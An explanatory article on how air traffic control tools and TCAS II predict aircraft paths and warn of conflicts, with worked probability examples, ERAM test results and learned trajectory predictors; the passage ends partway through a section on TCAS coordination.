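# Keeping aircraft apart with automated systems: collision avoidance as an approximation problem

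## How aircraft are kept apart, and what has to be approximated

Air traffic controllers and pilots keep aircraft from colliding in flight, with help from a growing number of computer programs. Programs on the ground warn controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Programs in the cockpit display an order to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The designers of these programs have to predict where aircraft will go, choose manoeuvres that keep them apart, and estimate the remaining risk. Nobody can do any of this exactly, so engineers approximate, measure the error, and try to reduce it with better models and data.

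### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for aviation, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers. Its *ATM Operational Concept Document* (ATM is air traffic management) names them strategic conflict management (planning), separation provision (separation by controllers) and collision avoidance (last-minute avoidance).

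Planning mostly happens before take-off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a long-standing rule that assigns odd altitudes, in thousands of feet, to eastbound aircraft and even ones to westbound aircraft. Two airliners flying towards each other along the same route then pass a thousand feet apart without anyone having to act.

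Controllers resolve the conflicts that remain after planning. Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are on crossing routes and will pass within two miles of each other. The controller turns one of them a few degrees and watches until they are clear. ICAO breaks this into four steps: detecting the conflict from current positions and predicted paths, working out a solution, passing it to the pilot, and monitoring the result. Near a small airfield with no control tower, pilots avoid each other by looking out of the window, a practice known as "see and avoid".

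Collision avoidance starts when separation has failed. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS II, a rule-based system that queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. It first gives the pilots a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre. When both aircraft have the equipment, one crew may get an instruction to climb and the other to descend. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the same layers and notes that a collision can ultimately be avoided by chance. A European Union regulation (2025) requires collision avoidance equipment on aeroplanes authorised to carry more than 19 passengers.

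According to ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), separation by controllers must reach its required level of safety without counting on the collision avoidance equipment on board, and that equipment must not depend on the components controllers use. Authorities therefore cannot let aircraft fly closer together in return for airlines fitting collision avoidance systems.

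### Distances, alerts and risk

The separation minimum is the smallest distance controllers must keep between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is often 3 nautical miles. A conflict is a predicted or actual breach of the separation minimum, so aircraft in conflict can still be far from colliding. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If each limit is drawn as a cylinder around an aircraft, the en route separation cylinder has about 37,000 times the volume of the NMAC cylinder.

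Engineers use the NMAC as a stand-in for a collision in simulation, so they can treat aircraft as moving points and ignore their shapes. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The NMAC's dimensions came from the typical size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have since proposed smaller ones for small drones.

ICAO defines separation minima as the distances that hold collision risk to an acceptable level. However, Thompson and Flavin (2006), in *Surveillance Accuracy Requirements in Support of Separation Services*, found that the original 3-mile and 5-mile figures were not based on any specific analysis, drawing on the work of a historian at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Military precedent, the limits of early radar and a wish for numbers that pilots would accept all seem to have played a part. The figures then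 proved safe in use.

Better radar alone does not justify smaller separation minima, because a controller's instruction takes time to reach the pilot over a shared radio channel, and fast aircraft cover a lot of ground in the meantime. Thompson and Flavin point out that a calculation that considered only surveillance, and assumed it was perfect, would wrongly show that the minima could shrink substantially. Surveillance still affects which minimum applies. The FAA's *Micro-EARTS 3 Mile Operations* (2026), a notice issued in August, lets facilities that use one particular radar-processing system apply the 3-mile minimum at and below 23,000 feet.

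Look-ahead time is how far into the future a system predicts flight paths. Controllers' tools predict minutes ahead, while collision avoidance systems act mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. A longer look-ahead leaves room for a gentle correction but makes the prediction less accurate, which causes unnecessary alerts.

A nuisance alert is an alert in an encounter that would have been safe without it. Under EUROCONTROL's test, a resolution advisory is a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 750 feet vertically and, at the same time, within 2 nautical miles horizontally (1.2 nautical miles below about 10,000 feet). Manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s that worked well in staged encounters. These designs were abandoned because, in busy airspace around airports, they would have produced so many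 unnecessary alerts that crews would have stopped believing them.

The usual measure of benefit is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

A risk ratio of 0% means that the system removes all the risk, and 100% means that it makes no difference. The numerator includes both unresolved risk, where an encounter ends in an NMAC despite the system, and induced risk, where the aircraft would have passed safely but the advisory brings them together. If 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system, and 80 of those plus 20 others do with it, the risk ratio is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. Because the ratio is relative, a system with a low ratio can still leave a lot of danger in very dangerous airspace.

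### Where positions come from

Primary radar sends out pulses and times the echo from the aircraft's skin, which gives a distance and a direction. Direction is less accurate, because a fixed error in angle becomes a larger error in position as the aircraft gets further away. An error of a tenth of a degree misplaces an aircraft by about 420 feet at 40 nautical miles from the antenna and by about 2,100 feet at 200. Secondary radar sends a query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. The simplest transponders return only an identity code, Mode C transponders add altitude, and Mode S transponders add a unique address and can exchange data. Transponders report altitude rounded to fixed steps. TCAS II queries the same transponders from the air. It measures distance well from the timing of the reply, but measures bearing poorly from small differences in the signal at its antenna.

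With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aircraft itself calculates its position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it about once a second to ground stations and any aircraft with a receiver. Its accuracy does not decline with distance from the ground station, but depends on the satellite signal, which an attacker can jam or fake. Airliner systems check ADS-B reports against their own transponder queries. ACAS sXu, the small-drone member of the ACAS X family that succeeds TCAS II, uses ADS-B as a primary source, and EUROCONTROL warns that corrupted signals could lead it to issue wrong or unnecessary advisories.

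All these sources except primary radar need working equipment on the other aircraft. Many gliders and ultralights have no transponder. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Mato Grosso in Brazil. Both carried TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's system could not detect it and the Embraer's own system went into standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died. Secondary radar and airborne collision avoidance both rely on the transponder, so collision avoidance, the last layer, is less independent in practice than ICAO would like.

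### Four approximations

Present positions are the easiest of the four unknowns to estimate. Tracking software combines successive reports, each slightly wrong, into a running estimate of an aircraft's position and speed. TCAS II uses a single best estimate, while ACAS X uses a set of possible states weighted by likelihood, so that its advice takes uncertainty in the track into account.

Future positions are harder to estimate because wind and intentions are uncertain. If a poor wind forecast makes a program's estimate of an aircraft's speed wrong by 10 knots, its predicted position is off by about 500 feet after 30 seconds and by more than 3 nautical miles after 20 minutes, which is most of the separation minimum. Unknown intentions can make even a short prediction wrong. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 11,000 feet and another is climbing towards it through 9,500 feet at 2,000 feet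 a minute. Extended in a straight line, the climb reaches 11,000 feet in 45 seconds. But if the controller has cleared the climbing aircraft only to 10,000 feet, its crew will level off and pass safely underneath. The radar data up to that moment are the same in both cases, so engineers have to assume either a straight line or a spread of possible accelerations, each with a probability.

Once somebody has settled those assumptions and decided how many unnecessary alerts are acceptable to avoid one collision, the best manoeuvre can be calculated, but only approximately. Altitude, speed and time vary continuously, so an encounter can be in infinitely many states, and a pilot needs the answer within seconds. The usual approach is to solve the problem on a grid. A grid with 50 points for each of four quantities has 6.25 million points, and halving the spacing in every direction multiplies that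 by sixteen. Katz and colleagues say the grid has to be fine enough to capture what matters and coarse enough to compute.

The whole arrangement fails too rarely for anyone to observe the failure rate directly. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, and a plain simulation would need billions of encounters to estimate it reliably. Analysts can sample more efficiently, but their encounters still come from a statistical model of how aircraft behave. EUROCONTROL cautions that its own risk ratio for TCAS II is a theoretical calculation, "based on models rather than on real traffic".

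### Model error and solution error

These approximations can go wrong in two ways. Model error is the gap between the world and the designers' model of it. Solution error is the gap between the exact solution to that model and the answer the system stores or computes.

TCAS II, for instance, projects each manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds. If the pilot takes twelve seconds or manoeuvres in the opposite direction, that is model error. Solution error can occur in a system that looks up its advice in a table, where an advisory may be slightly wrong because the true altitude lies between two grid points. Risk estimates have solution error when too few encounters are simulated, and model error when the simulated encounters do not resemble real traffic.

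Engineers can usually reduce solution error with more computing, and they can measure it by comparing a rough answer with a finer one. In some cases they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every case the assumptions cover. More computing cannot show whether the assumptions are right. That takes evidence from real flights, which is scarcest for the rare events that matter most. One partial check is to vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, did this after using a collision risk model to compare ADS-B with radar. It calculated how much the required separation changed with the assumptions, both when satellite positioning was working properly and when it had a fault.

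### The collision record

Mid-air collisions have become much rarer under this arrangement. Katz and colleagues report that the world's jet transport traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the mid-air collision rate fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Those figures imply that collisions fell from more than one a year to about one every nine years.

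It is hard to say how much any single system contributed to this. Katz and colleagues credit advances in air traffic control, training, procedures and collision avoidance technology, and describe TCAS as an important contributor since its wide introduction in the mid-1990s. But altitude-reporting transponders and ground-based conflict warnings had begun to arrive in the 1970s. As a rough comparison, general aviation in the United States has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, some 160 times the jet rate. Most of those aircraft lack collision avoidance systems, but their pilots also rely more on seeing and avoiding other aircraft and often fly in crowded airspace near airports, so the gap does not measure the effect of the equipment alone.

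The record is also of little use for judging a new system. Suppose a replacement went into every jet tomorrow and an authority wanted 95% confidence, from flight experience alone, that collisions were no more frequent than one per 650 million hours. If collisions occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>, which falls below 5% once λT reaches about 3. The authority would need about 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic at its present volume.

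Regulators cannot wait that long, so they have to judge a new system largely on its approximations: how well its predictions match recorded flights, how close its advice is to the best available, and how low its simulated risk is. When does a more accurate approximation justify a claim of safety?

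## Conflict warnings for controllers: predicting flight paths up to twenty minutes ahead

Controllers in busy airspace get automated conflict warnings over two ranges of time. The longer-range tool is the conflict probe, which in the United States is part of the FAA's en route computer system, ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization). European centres call their version medium-term conflict detection. Both compare aircraft's predicted paths up to about 20 minutes ahead. The reference article *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* describes the usual procedure, in which the program notifies a planning controller, who decides whether to act or keep watching and can test a change with a "what-if" tool. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL was pleased with two years of live trials at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome, where early warnings let planning controllers rearrange traffic, which reduced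 last-minute decisions.

The shorter-range tool is the short-term conflict alert, known in the United States as Conflict Alert. Under EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines, it gives up to two minutes' warning, and its only purpose is to catch conflicts the controller has overlooked. Centres are supposed to ignore it when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can handle. Conflict probes are decision-support tools, and a centre may use them to handle more traffic. An inaccurate probe could therefore do more damage than an inaccurate alert, because the centre may already have relied on it to let in extra aircraft. The guidelines also require the system to show controllers when the short-term alert is out of service. The on-screen alert was out of service at Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision in 2002.

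### From flight plan to predicted path

Every conflict probe predicts a path for each aircraft, allows for error in it, compares the paths in pairs, and alerts the controller when a pair crosses some threshold. The path has four dimensions: two for horizontal position, one for altitude and one for time.

In *Definition and Demonstration of a Methodology for Validating Aircraft Trajectory Predictors*, Vivona, Paglione and colleagues describe how a program predicts a flight path. It starts with the constraints on the flight, such as the filed route, the altitude the controller has cleared and any altitude restrictions along the way. It then picks manoeuvres to satisfy them, such as a climb followed by a level cruise. Finally, it calculates the aircraft's motion using performance equations and a wind forecast. An error in the constraints carries through to the later steps, so a program given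 the wrong route will predict the wrong path even if its equations are perfect.

Many programs take their performance equations from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which balances the work the engines do against the height and speed the aircraft gains:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × true airspeed ÷ (mass × gravity) × energy share factor

The energy share factor is the fraction of the surplus power that goes into height rather than speed. Mass is the difficult term because controllers do not know how heavy an aircraft is. If the program assumes a climb of 2,000 feet a minute but the aircraft is 10% heavier than the standard figure, it climbs at about 1,820 feet a minute with the same thrust and drag. After ten minutes it is about 1,800 feet lower than predicted.

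In level cruise, the main error in a predicted position is along the track. The autopilot corrects sideways drift, so the cross-track error stays roughly constant. But it normally holds a set airspeed and lets the ground speed vary with the wind, because constant throttle changes waste fuel. An error in the wind forecast therefore causes a position error that grows with time. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, give typical figures for the United States at the time: a cross-track error from under 0.5 to over 1 nautical mile, and an along-track error that grows by 0.25 nautical miles a minute. These are root-mean-square errors, which equal the standard deviation for a bell curve centred on zero. The along-track growth corresponds to a speed error of 15 knots and adds up to 5 nautical miles over 20 minutes.

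### Turning position errors into a probability

Paielli and Erzberger worked at NASA's Ames Research Center when the FAA was considering "free flight", in which airlines would choose more direct routes. They wanted to know when a controller should intervene, since an early correction is gentler but more likely to prove unnecessary. They therefore needed the probability that two given aircraft would come closer than the required separation if nobody intervened.

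They modelled each aircraft's prediction error as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the predicted position and stretched along the direction of flight. Analysis of live traffic had shown that the errors were roughly of this shape. Only the position of one aircraft relative to the other matters, so they added the two error covariances, which describe the size and direction of the spread, into one:

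combined covariance = covariance of aircraft A + covariance of aircraft B − errors common to both

They could then treat one aircraft as exactly located, with a circle of 5 nautical miles around it, and give all the uncertainty to the other. If both fly straight at constant speed during the encounter, the circle sweeps out a strip 10 miles wide along the direction of relative motion. The pair will lose separation if the uncertain aircraft is really anywhere in that strip. By stretching and rotating the coordinates until the error ellipse became a circle, Paielli and Erzberger reduced the calculation to one dimension. In the original coordinates the result is equivalent to:

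P = Φ((5 − d) ÷ s) − Φ((−5 − d) ÷ s)

Here d is the predicted miss distance in nautical miles, s is the standard deviation of the relative position measured across the strip, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose two aircraft cross at right angles at equal speed, and the program predicts that they will miss each other by 8 nautical miles. Each aircraft's along-track direction is the other's cross-track direction, so the combined error, s = √(a² + c²), is the same in every direction. Here a is each aircraft's along-track error and c is its cross-track error. Suppose also that c is 0.5 miles and a grows by 0.25 miles a minute.

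- Twenty minutes before the crossing, a = 5 and s = √25.25 ≈ 5.02. Then P = Φ(−0.60) − Φ(−2.59) ≈ 0.275 − 0.005, or about 27%.
- Five minutes before it, a = 1.25 and s = √1.81 ≈ 1.35. Then P = Φ(−2.23) − Φ(−9.66) ≈ 0.013, or about 1%.

A cross-track error of 0.5 miles is at the favourable end of Paielli and Erzberger's range. Their own examples use 1 mile, which leaves the 20-minute figure at 27% but raises the 5-minute figure to 3%. The same formula, with c back at 0.5, gives the chance of losing separation for other pairs crossing at right angles:

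| Predicted miss distance | 5 minutes ahead | 10 minutes ahead | 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nautical miles | over 99.9% | 95% | 68% |
| 4 nautical miles | 77% | 65% | 54% |
| 8 nautical miles | 1% | 12% | 27% |

Suppose a centre sets its probe to alert when the probability of conflict is above 50%. Of every 100 pairs with a predicted miss of zero 20 minutes ahead, 32 would have passed safely anyway, so their alerts are nuisance alerts. The probe reports none of the pairs with a predicted miss of 8 miles, but 27 of every 100 will lose separation unless somebody notices later. Lowering the threshold to 20% would catch those 27 but add 73 nuisance alerts. Five minutes ahead, the choice of whether to alert is easy for both groups, but it is still difficult for pairs with a predicted miss of 4 miles, nearly a quarter of which will turn out to be safe.

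The probe recalculates as the aircraft approach each other, so a conflict it misses at 20 minutes may still show up at 10, though controllers would have less time to resolve it. If better data halved the growth of the along-track error, the table's 20-minute column would match its 10-minute column.

Paielli and Erzberger checked their formula by simulating a million randomly disturbed flights for each of 72 encounter geometries. The largest disagreement was 1.8 percentage points, and they would have accepted about 5. Part of this disagreement arose because the formula treats the prediction error as fixed during the encounter, when it actually keeps growing. *Probability estimation in aircraft conflict detection*, by Seyedi Pour, Nobahari and Prandini, later gave a method that calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each estimate. Both checks concern only solution error, because the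 simulations and the bounds assume the same bell curves as the formula, so neither could reveal that real errors behave differently.

Two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks fly through the same wind, so much of the forecasting error cancels out when one position is subtracted from the other. Paielli and Erzberger left this shared error out of their examples because it was hard to model, and they warned that the true conflict probabilities at small crossing angles would be higher than the ones they plotted. Conflicts are also harder to predict during climbs and descents, where along-track errors grow faster. The formula for conflict probability no longer applies, so a program has to integrate numerically or use a rule of thumb.

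### How accurate the tools turned out to be

The FAA formally tested ERAM's predictor and probe in September 2007. The testers had recordings of real traffic, but these contained hardly any conflicts because controllers had kept the aircraft apart. The testers therefore shifted the times of each recorded flight by a constant, which put aircraft on conflicting paths while keeping the quirks of real radar data and real flying.

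Vivona and colleagues report that ERAM failed six of its eight requirements. It missed 6.7% of conflicts between aircraft, against a permitted 2.5%. The predicted altitude was wrong by more than 500 feet at some point in about 0.9% of level flight segments, against a permitted 0.16%. Engineers revised the software for a year, and in November 2008 it met all eight requirements. The FAA had derived the requirements from the performance of the system ERAM was replacing, so meeting them showed that the new probe was at least as good as the old one. It did not show how many missed alerts a controller can safely handle.

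The test data also support the description of cruise errors that Paielli and Erzberger had used a decade earlier. For aircraft following their filed routes, the total horizontal error had a correlation of 0.99 with the along-track error and only 0.17 with the cross-track error. Vivona and colleagues then examined the 158 route-following flights with the largest along-track errors. After the revisions, the errors were smaller for 150 of these flights, by as much as 32 nautical miles, and larger for the other eight, in one case by 26 miles.

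The percentage of the time a probe is right depends on whether we count the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignores. Suppose 1,000 pairs cross a sector and 10 of them would lose separation. A probe that catches 9 of the 10 and raises 9 nuisance alerts is right about 990 pairs, or 99%, but a probe that never alerted would also score 99%. If we leave out the 981 pairs that the first probe correctly ignored, it is right in 9 cases out of 19, or 47%.

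Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, looked for a reliability standard for ERAM's conflict probe. They pooled earlier experiments on how reliable automation must be before it helps people and arrived at 65% correct, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The probe met that standard when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none of them. They argued that a correct answer should count only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers would have to help decide which encounters belong in the test.

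Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 short-term conflict alerts at American facilities with voice recordings to see how controllers responded. Controllers made no response to 62% of the alerts in en route centres and 44% of those in terminal facilities, and none of the ignored alerts led to an official error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisances or unnecessary, a broad category that includes alerts about real conflicts the controller was already resolving. Even so, a controller who has learned that most alerts need no action may be slow to respond to one that does, and the researchers recommended that the FAA make cutting nuisance alerts a top priority.

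How much an imperfect probe helps also depends on where its warnings appear. In a simulation with eight controllers, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, found that controllers used the probe only when its alerts appeared on the radar controller's own display. It then improved their performance, even though a technical fault had made it less reliable than the experimenters intended. The controllers disliked the many yellow, lower-priority alerts from the version without improved algorithms.

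### Better weather and mass data, and learned predictors

For aircraft that keep to their plans, engineers can reduce the error by giving the program better information about the air and the aircraft. Climb predictions have much room to improve. In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026) compared BADA's standard climb for a Boeing 737-800 with 50 recorded climbs. The standard climb lasted 499 seconds, and the real aircraft's times to reach 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. At 2,000 feet a minute, that is about 1,850 feet of altitude, nearly twice the vertical minimum.

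Hodgkin and Pepper, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Thomas, of NATS, the British air traffic control company, kept BADA's equations and used machine learning only for the thrust and airspeed that go into them. They summarised each recorded thrust and speed profile as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few standard shapes. They then trained two kinds of statistical model to predict a probability distribution for the weights from the forecast wind and temperature, the airline, the airport of origin and similar facts. Drawing weights at random from that distribution and passing them through BADA gives many possible climbs, all consistent with the physics. They discarded any climb whose rate fell below 500 feet a minute, the legal minimum.

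The data covered about 79,600 flights by ten types of aircraft, recorded on 60 days between May 2019 and April 2020, with matching forecasts from the UK Met Office. Across six measures of skill, the new models did 20% better than an earlier version that had learned the spread of climbs but took no account of weather or airline. The comparison is fair because the baseline was itself a learned probabilistic model rather than BADA alone. The data are uneven, though, with 30,182 flights by the 737-800 and only 318 by the Beechcraft King Air 200, a small turboprop.

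Ground systems can't observe an aircraft's mass and engine settings directly, but these can be inferred from how it climbs. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, use this to correct predictions during flight with a technique called particle filtering. The program starts with a large set of candidate climbs fitted to past flights of the same aircraft type. When a new radar report arrives every six seconds, the program gives more weight to the candidates that match it and replaces those that fit badly. After a few minutes the remaining candidates resemble the actual aircraft, and their spread shows how uncertain the rest of the climb is. The method improved the estimated time of reaching the top of the climb by 46.3%, and the bottom of the descent by 64.7%, compared with the best of the benchmark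 methods, which included BADA and a standard tracking filter.

A filter like this has to run the prediction many times, so Pepper and colleagues replaced BADA's equations with simpler linear ones, which took about 0.8 milliseconds per climb instead of 4 but were less accurate. In the lower part of the climb, the linear model's root-mean-square difference from BADA stayed within about 35 feet for the 737-800 but was more than 1,300 feet for the Dash 8, a turboprop airliner. A solution error of more than 1,300 feet would be enough to put the aircraft at the wrong flight level.

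Other groups leave out the physics and train a neural network on recorded tracks alone. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and Brusset, 2026) describes a generative model trained on 1.15 million stretches of ADS-B data from the San Francisco Bay Area. The model takes an aircraft's recent track and generates a possible continuation, and running it repeatedly gives a map of where the aircraft is likely to be. The network was trained without charts or route names, but its output reproduced the shape of a published departure procedure from San Francisco airport. Its error grew gradually with look-ahead time. Petit and colleagues suggest using the maps to estimate conflict risk.

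*ASCENT* (2026) does something similar for light aircraft near airfields without a control tower, and gave the best results so far on two public collections of their tracks, TrajAir and TartanAviation. It has no weather input, and it learns runway positions indirectly from the tracks, so it needs further training to work at a different airfield. Pilots at these airfields announce their intentions over the radio, and *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports better predictions of where an aircraft is heading when the model also uses language.

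Hodgkin and colleagues doubt that networks of this kind suit en route airspace. Near an airport, most aircraft follow the same few procedures, so past tracks are a good guide. En route, an aircraft's path depends on the controller's instructions, and over a long look-ahead it may include manoeuvres that have not yet begun. Using the networks to detect conflicts raises another difficulty, because recorded tracks show what aircraft did after controllers intervened, whereas a probe has to predict what will happen if no one intervenes. A network that had learned its traffic perfectly would predict that aircraft on conflicting paths usually turn away. ERAM's testers shifted their recordings in time to get around the same problem.

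### When the plan itself changes

All the calculations so far treat errors as scatter around a plan, but many of the worst errors come from using the wrong plan. An aircraft cruising 2,000 feet above another has a typical altitude error of about 100 feet, so it has almost no chance of drifting to within 1,000 feet. But if the controller clears it to descend, the two may be in conflict within a minute. Widening the bell curve would not fix this, because a curve wide enough to cover every possible clearance would put each aircraft in conflict with everything above and below it.

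In ERAM's failed test, for example, a Boeing 737-700 was cruising at 39,000 feet from the Cayman Islands to Newark. ERAM had wrongly modelled an altitude restriction at 21,000 feet, so it repeatedly predicted that the aircraft would start descending long before it did. Many other arrivals through the Washington centre's airspace had the same problem. Vivona and colleagues identified 36 flights with unacceptable errors in level flight. Together, these flights produced 36 nuisance alerts before the corrections and 22 after. Missing information can cause similar errors. If a controller gives an aircraft a short cut by radio but does not type it in, the program keeps predicting the longer route and a later descent.

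Changes of plan are also behind many real losses of separation. Paielli reports in *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace* that, of the cases he and his colleagues had studied, all officially blamed on controller error, about 43% resulted directly from an altitude clearance. In one, an Embraer regional jet was cruising at about 36,000 feet and a Boeing 757 was approaching almost head-on at 35,000. The controller cleared the Embraer down to 28,000 feet, and the aircraft lost separation 39 seconds later. They came within 2 nautical miles and 300 feet of each other. Better wind data would not have helped, because both aircraft were exactly where the program expected them until the controller issued the clearance.

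Engineers have mostly responded by giving the program the plan as well as the track. Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues observe in *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data* that a program's ability to foresee a loss of separation depends as much on what data it has as on their quality. EUROCONTROL's guidelines let the short-term alert use the altitude the controller has cleared and the altitude the pilots have selected on the autopilot, which modern transponders can send to the ground. When a climbing aircraft will level off safely below another, either altitude is enough to prevent a nuisance alert. Aircraft can also transmit by data link the whole path calculated by their flight management computer. By 2017 Europe had mandated the standard for exchanging such data, but the FAA had not. The aircraft's predicted path still has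 errors, but its computer has the weight and planned speeds, which ground systems have to estimate.

Paielli's work gives some idea of how much it helps a program to know the altitudes controllers have assigned. He tested TSAFE (Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment), a NASA program that looks about two minutes ahead and takes account of altitudes as soon as controllers type them in. Using recordings of 100 real controller errors, he simulated the altitude changes the program would have ordered, and they resolved 84 of the cases. He then added altitude entries that controllers had failed to make and corrected others to match what the pilots had understood. This raised the number to 94, so missing or mistaken entries accounted for 10 of the 16 failures. Paielli simulated only altitude changes and assumed that pilots would follow the program's instructions after about 10 seconds. In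 earlier tests, TSAFE gave timely warnings more consistently than the FAA's Conflict Alert and produced substantially fewer nuisance alerts.

Better data links cannot transmit decisions that nobody has made yet. Over 20 minutes a climbing aircraft may receive several new clearances, and some will depend on traffic that has yet to appear. A shorter look-ahead reduces this problem. Over two minutes, plans have little time to change, and an along-track error growing at 0.25 miles a minute reaches only half a mile. But the controller loses the chance to make the gentle early corrections that make a conflict probe useful and, as Allendoerfer and colleagues found, will often have acted already by that stage. Even two minutes may be too long in some cases. EUROCONTROL tells centres to train controllers to expect less of the short-term alert when an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, and accepts that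 the warning may then come too late.

With the Embraer, the older Conflict Alert could have detected the conflict only after the descent began, by which time separation may already be lost. TSAFE detected it as soon as the controller typed in the new altitude, a few seconds after speaking to the pilot. Paielli suggests that controllers enter each altitude before giving it to the pilot, so that the program can reject dangerous ones while the aircraft is still level.

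## TCAS II and the Überlingen collision of 2002

TCAS II is the last automated protection if a controller misses a conflict and the ground warnings come too late. It works from the distance, bearing and altitude of nearby aircraft, without flight plans, clearances or wind forecasts, and it has less than a minute to help. Its designers therefore gave it if-then rules that its computer applies to straight-line predictions every second.

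### From a straight line to an instruction

The computer extends the present motion of both aircraft at constant speed and estimates how long they have until they are closest to each other. Engineers call this estimate tau:

tau = distance between the aircraft ÷ closing speed

At a closing speed of 900 knots, two aircraft approach each other by a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they reach a threshold of 35 seconds when they are 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 nautical miles apart. The computer similarly calculates a time for altitude by dividing the vertical gap by the rate at which it is closing. It issues an advisory only if both times are below the threshold, or if the aircraft are already within a fixed distance or altitude of each other.

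The thresholds depend on altitude. The FAA sets them out in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), along with the vertical separation that an advisory has to achieve:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 (above ground) | 20 seconds | none | none |
| 1,000 (above ground) to 2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
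| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 feet |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |
| Above 42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 700 feet |

The times are shorter near the ground, where aircraft fly closer together and long thresholds would cause more unnecessary alerts. An FAA briefing for an ICAO meeting in 2024 gives the same ranges of 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories and 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories.

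Tau is only an approximation, and it can fail when aircraft close slowly. If one aircraft drifts towards another half a mile away at 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, too long to trigger an alert, although a slight turn could bring them together almost at once. The fixed distances cover this case. At 30,000 feet, for example, an intruder within 1.1 nautical miles meets the distance test whatever its closing speed.

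The other failure produces unnecessary alerts. Tau equals the true time to closest approach only if the aircraft are on course to hit each other. If they will miss by a horizontal distance m, with a relative speed v and a true time t to go, geometry gives:

tau = t + m² ÷ (v² × t)

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass 3 nautical miles apart at a relative speed of 900 knots. Tau falls to 35 seconds about 30 seconds before they pass, so the basic formula triggers an advisory. At that speed, any miss distance under about 4.4 nautical miles triggers one. Version 7.0 of the software, whose standard dates from 1997, added a filter that estimates the horizontal miss distance and withholds or cancels the advisory if the distance is large enough.

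Once the computer has classed an intruder as a threat, it selects an advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent for its own aircraft, assuming the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet a minute. It selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach, unless that means crossing the intruder's altitude and the other direction also gives enough separation. It then selects the weakest instruction in the chosen direction that achieves the separation in the table. In an example from Katz and colleagues, where the target is 400 feet, limiting or stopping the climb is not enough and a descent at 2,500 feet a minute is more than necessary, so the advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

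The five-second assumption matters. Suppose two airliners approach each other at 36,000 feet and one crew gets a "climb" advisory 35 seconds before closest approach. If the pilot responds in five seconds, the aircraft gains about 710 feet, which is more than the 600 required even if the other aircraft does nothing. If the pilot takes twelve seconds, the aircraft gains only about 535 feet.

After the first advisory, the computer keeps checking the projected separation and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. Its calculations assume that pilots respond to a stronger or reversed advisory within two and a half seconds, faster than to the first one.

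### Coordination and the estimated benefit

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers exchange radio messages once a second so that the advisories point in opposite directions. Usually one computer detects the threat slightly before the other, selects a direction, and sends a message that rules out the same direction for the other aircraft. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the computer on the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches its selection. The messages settle only the direction, and each computer chooses the strength of its own advisory.

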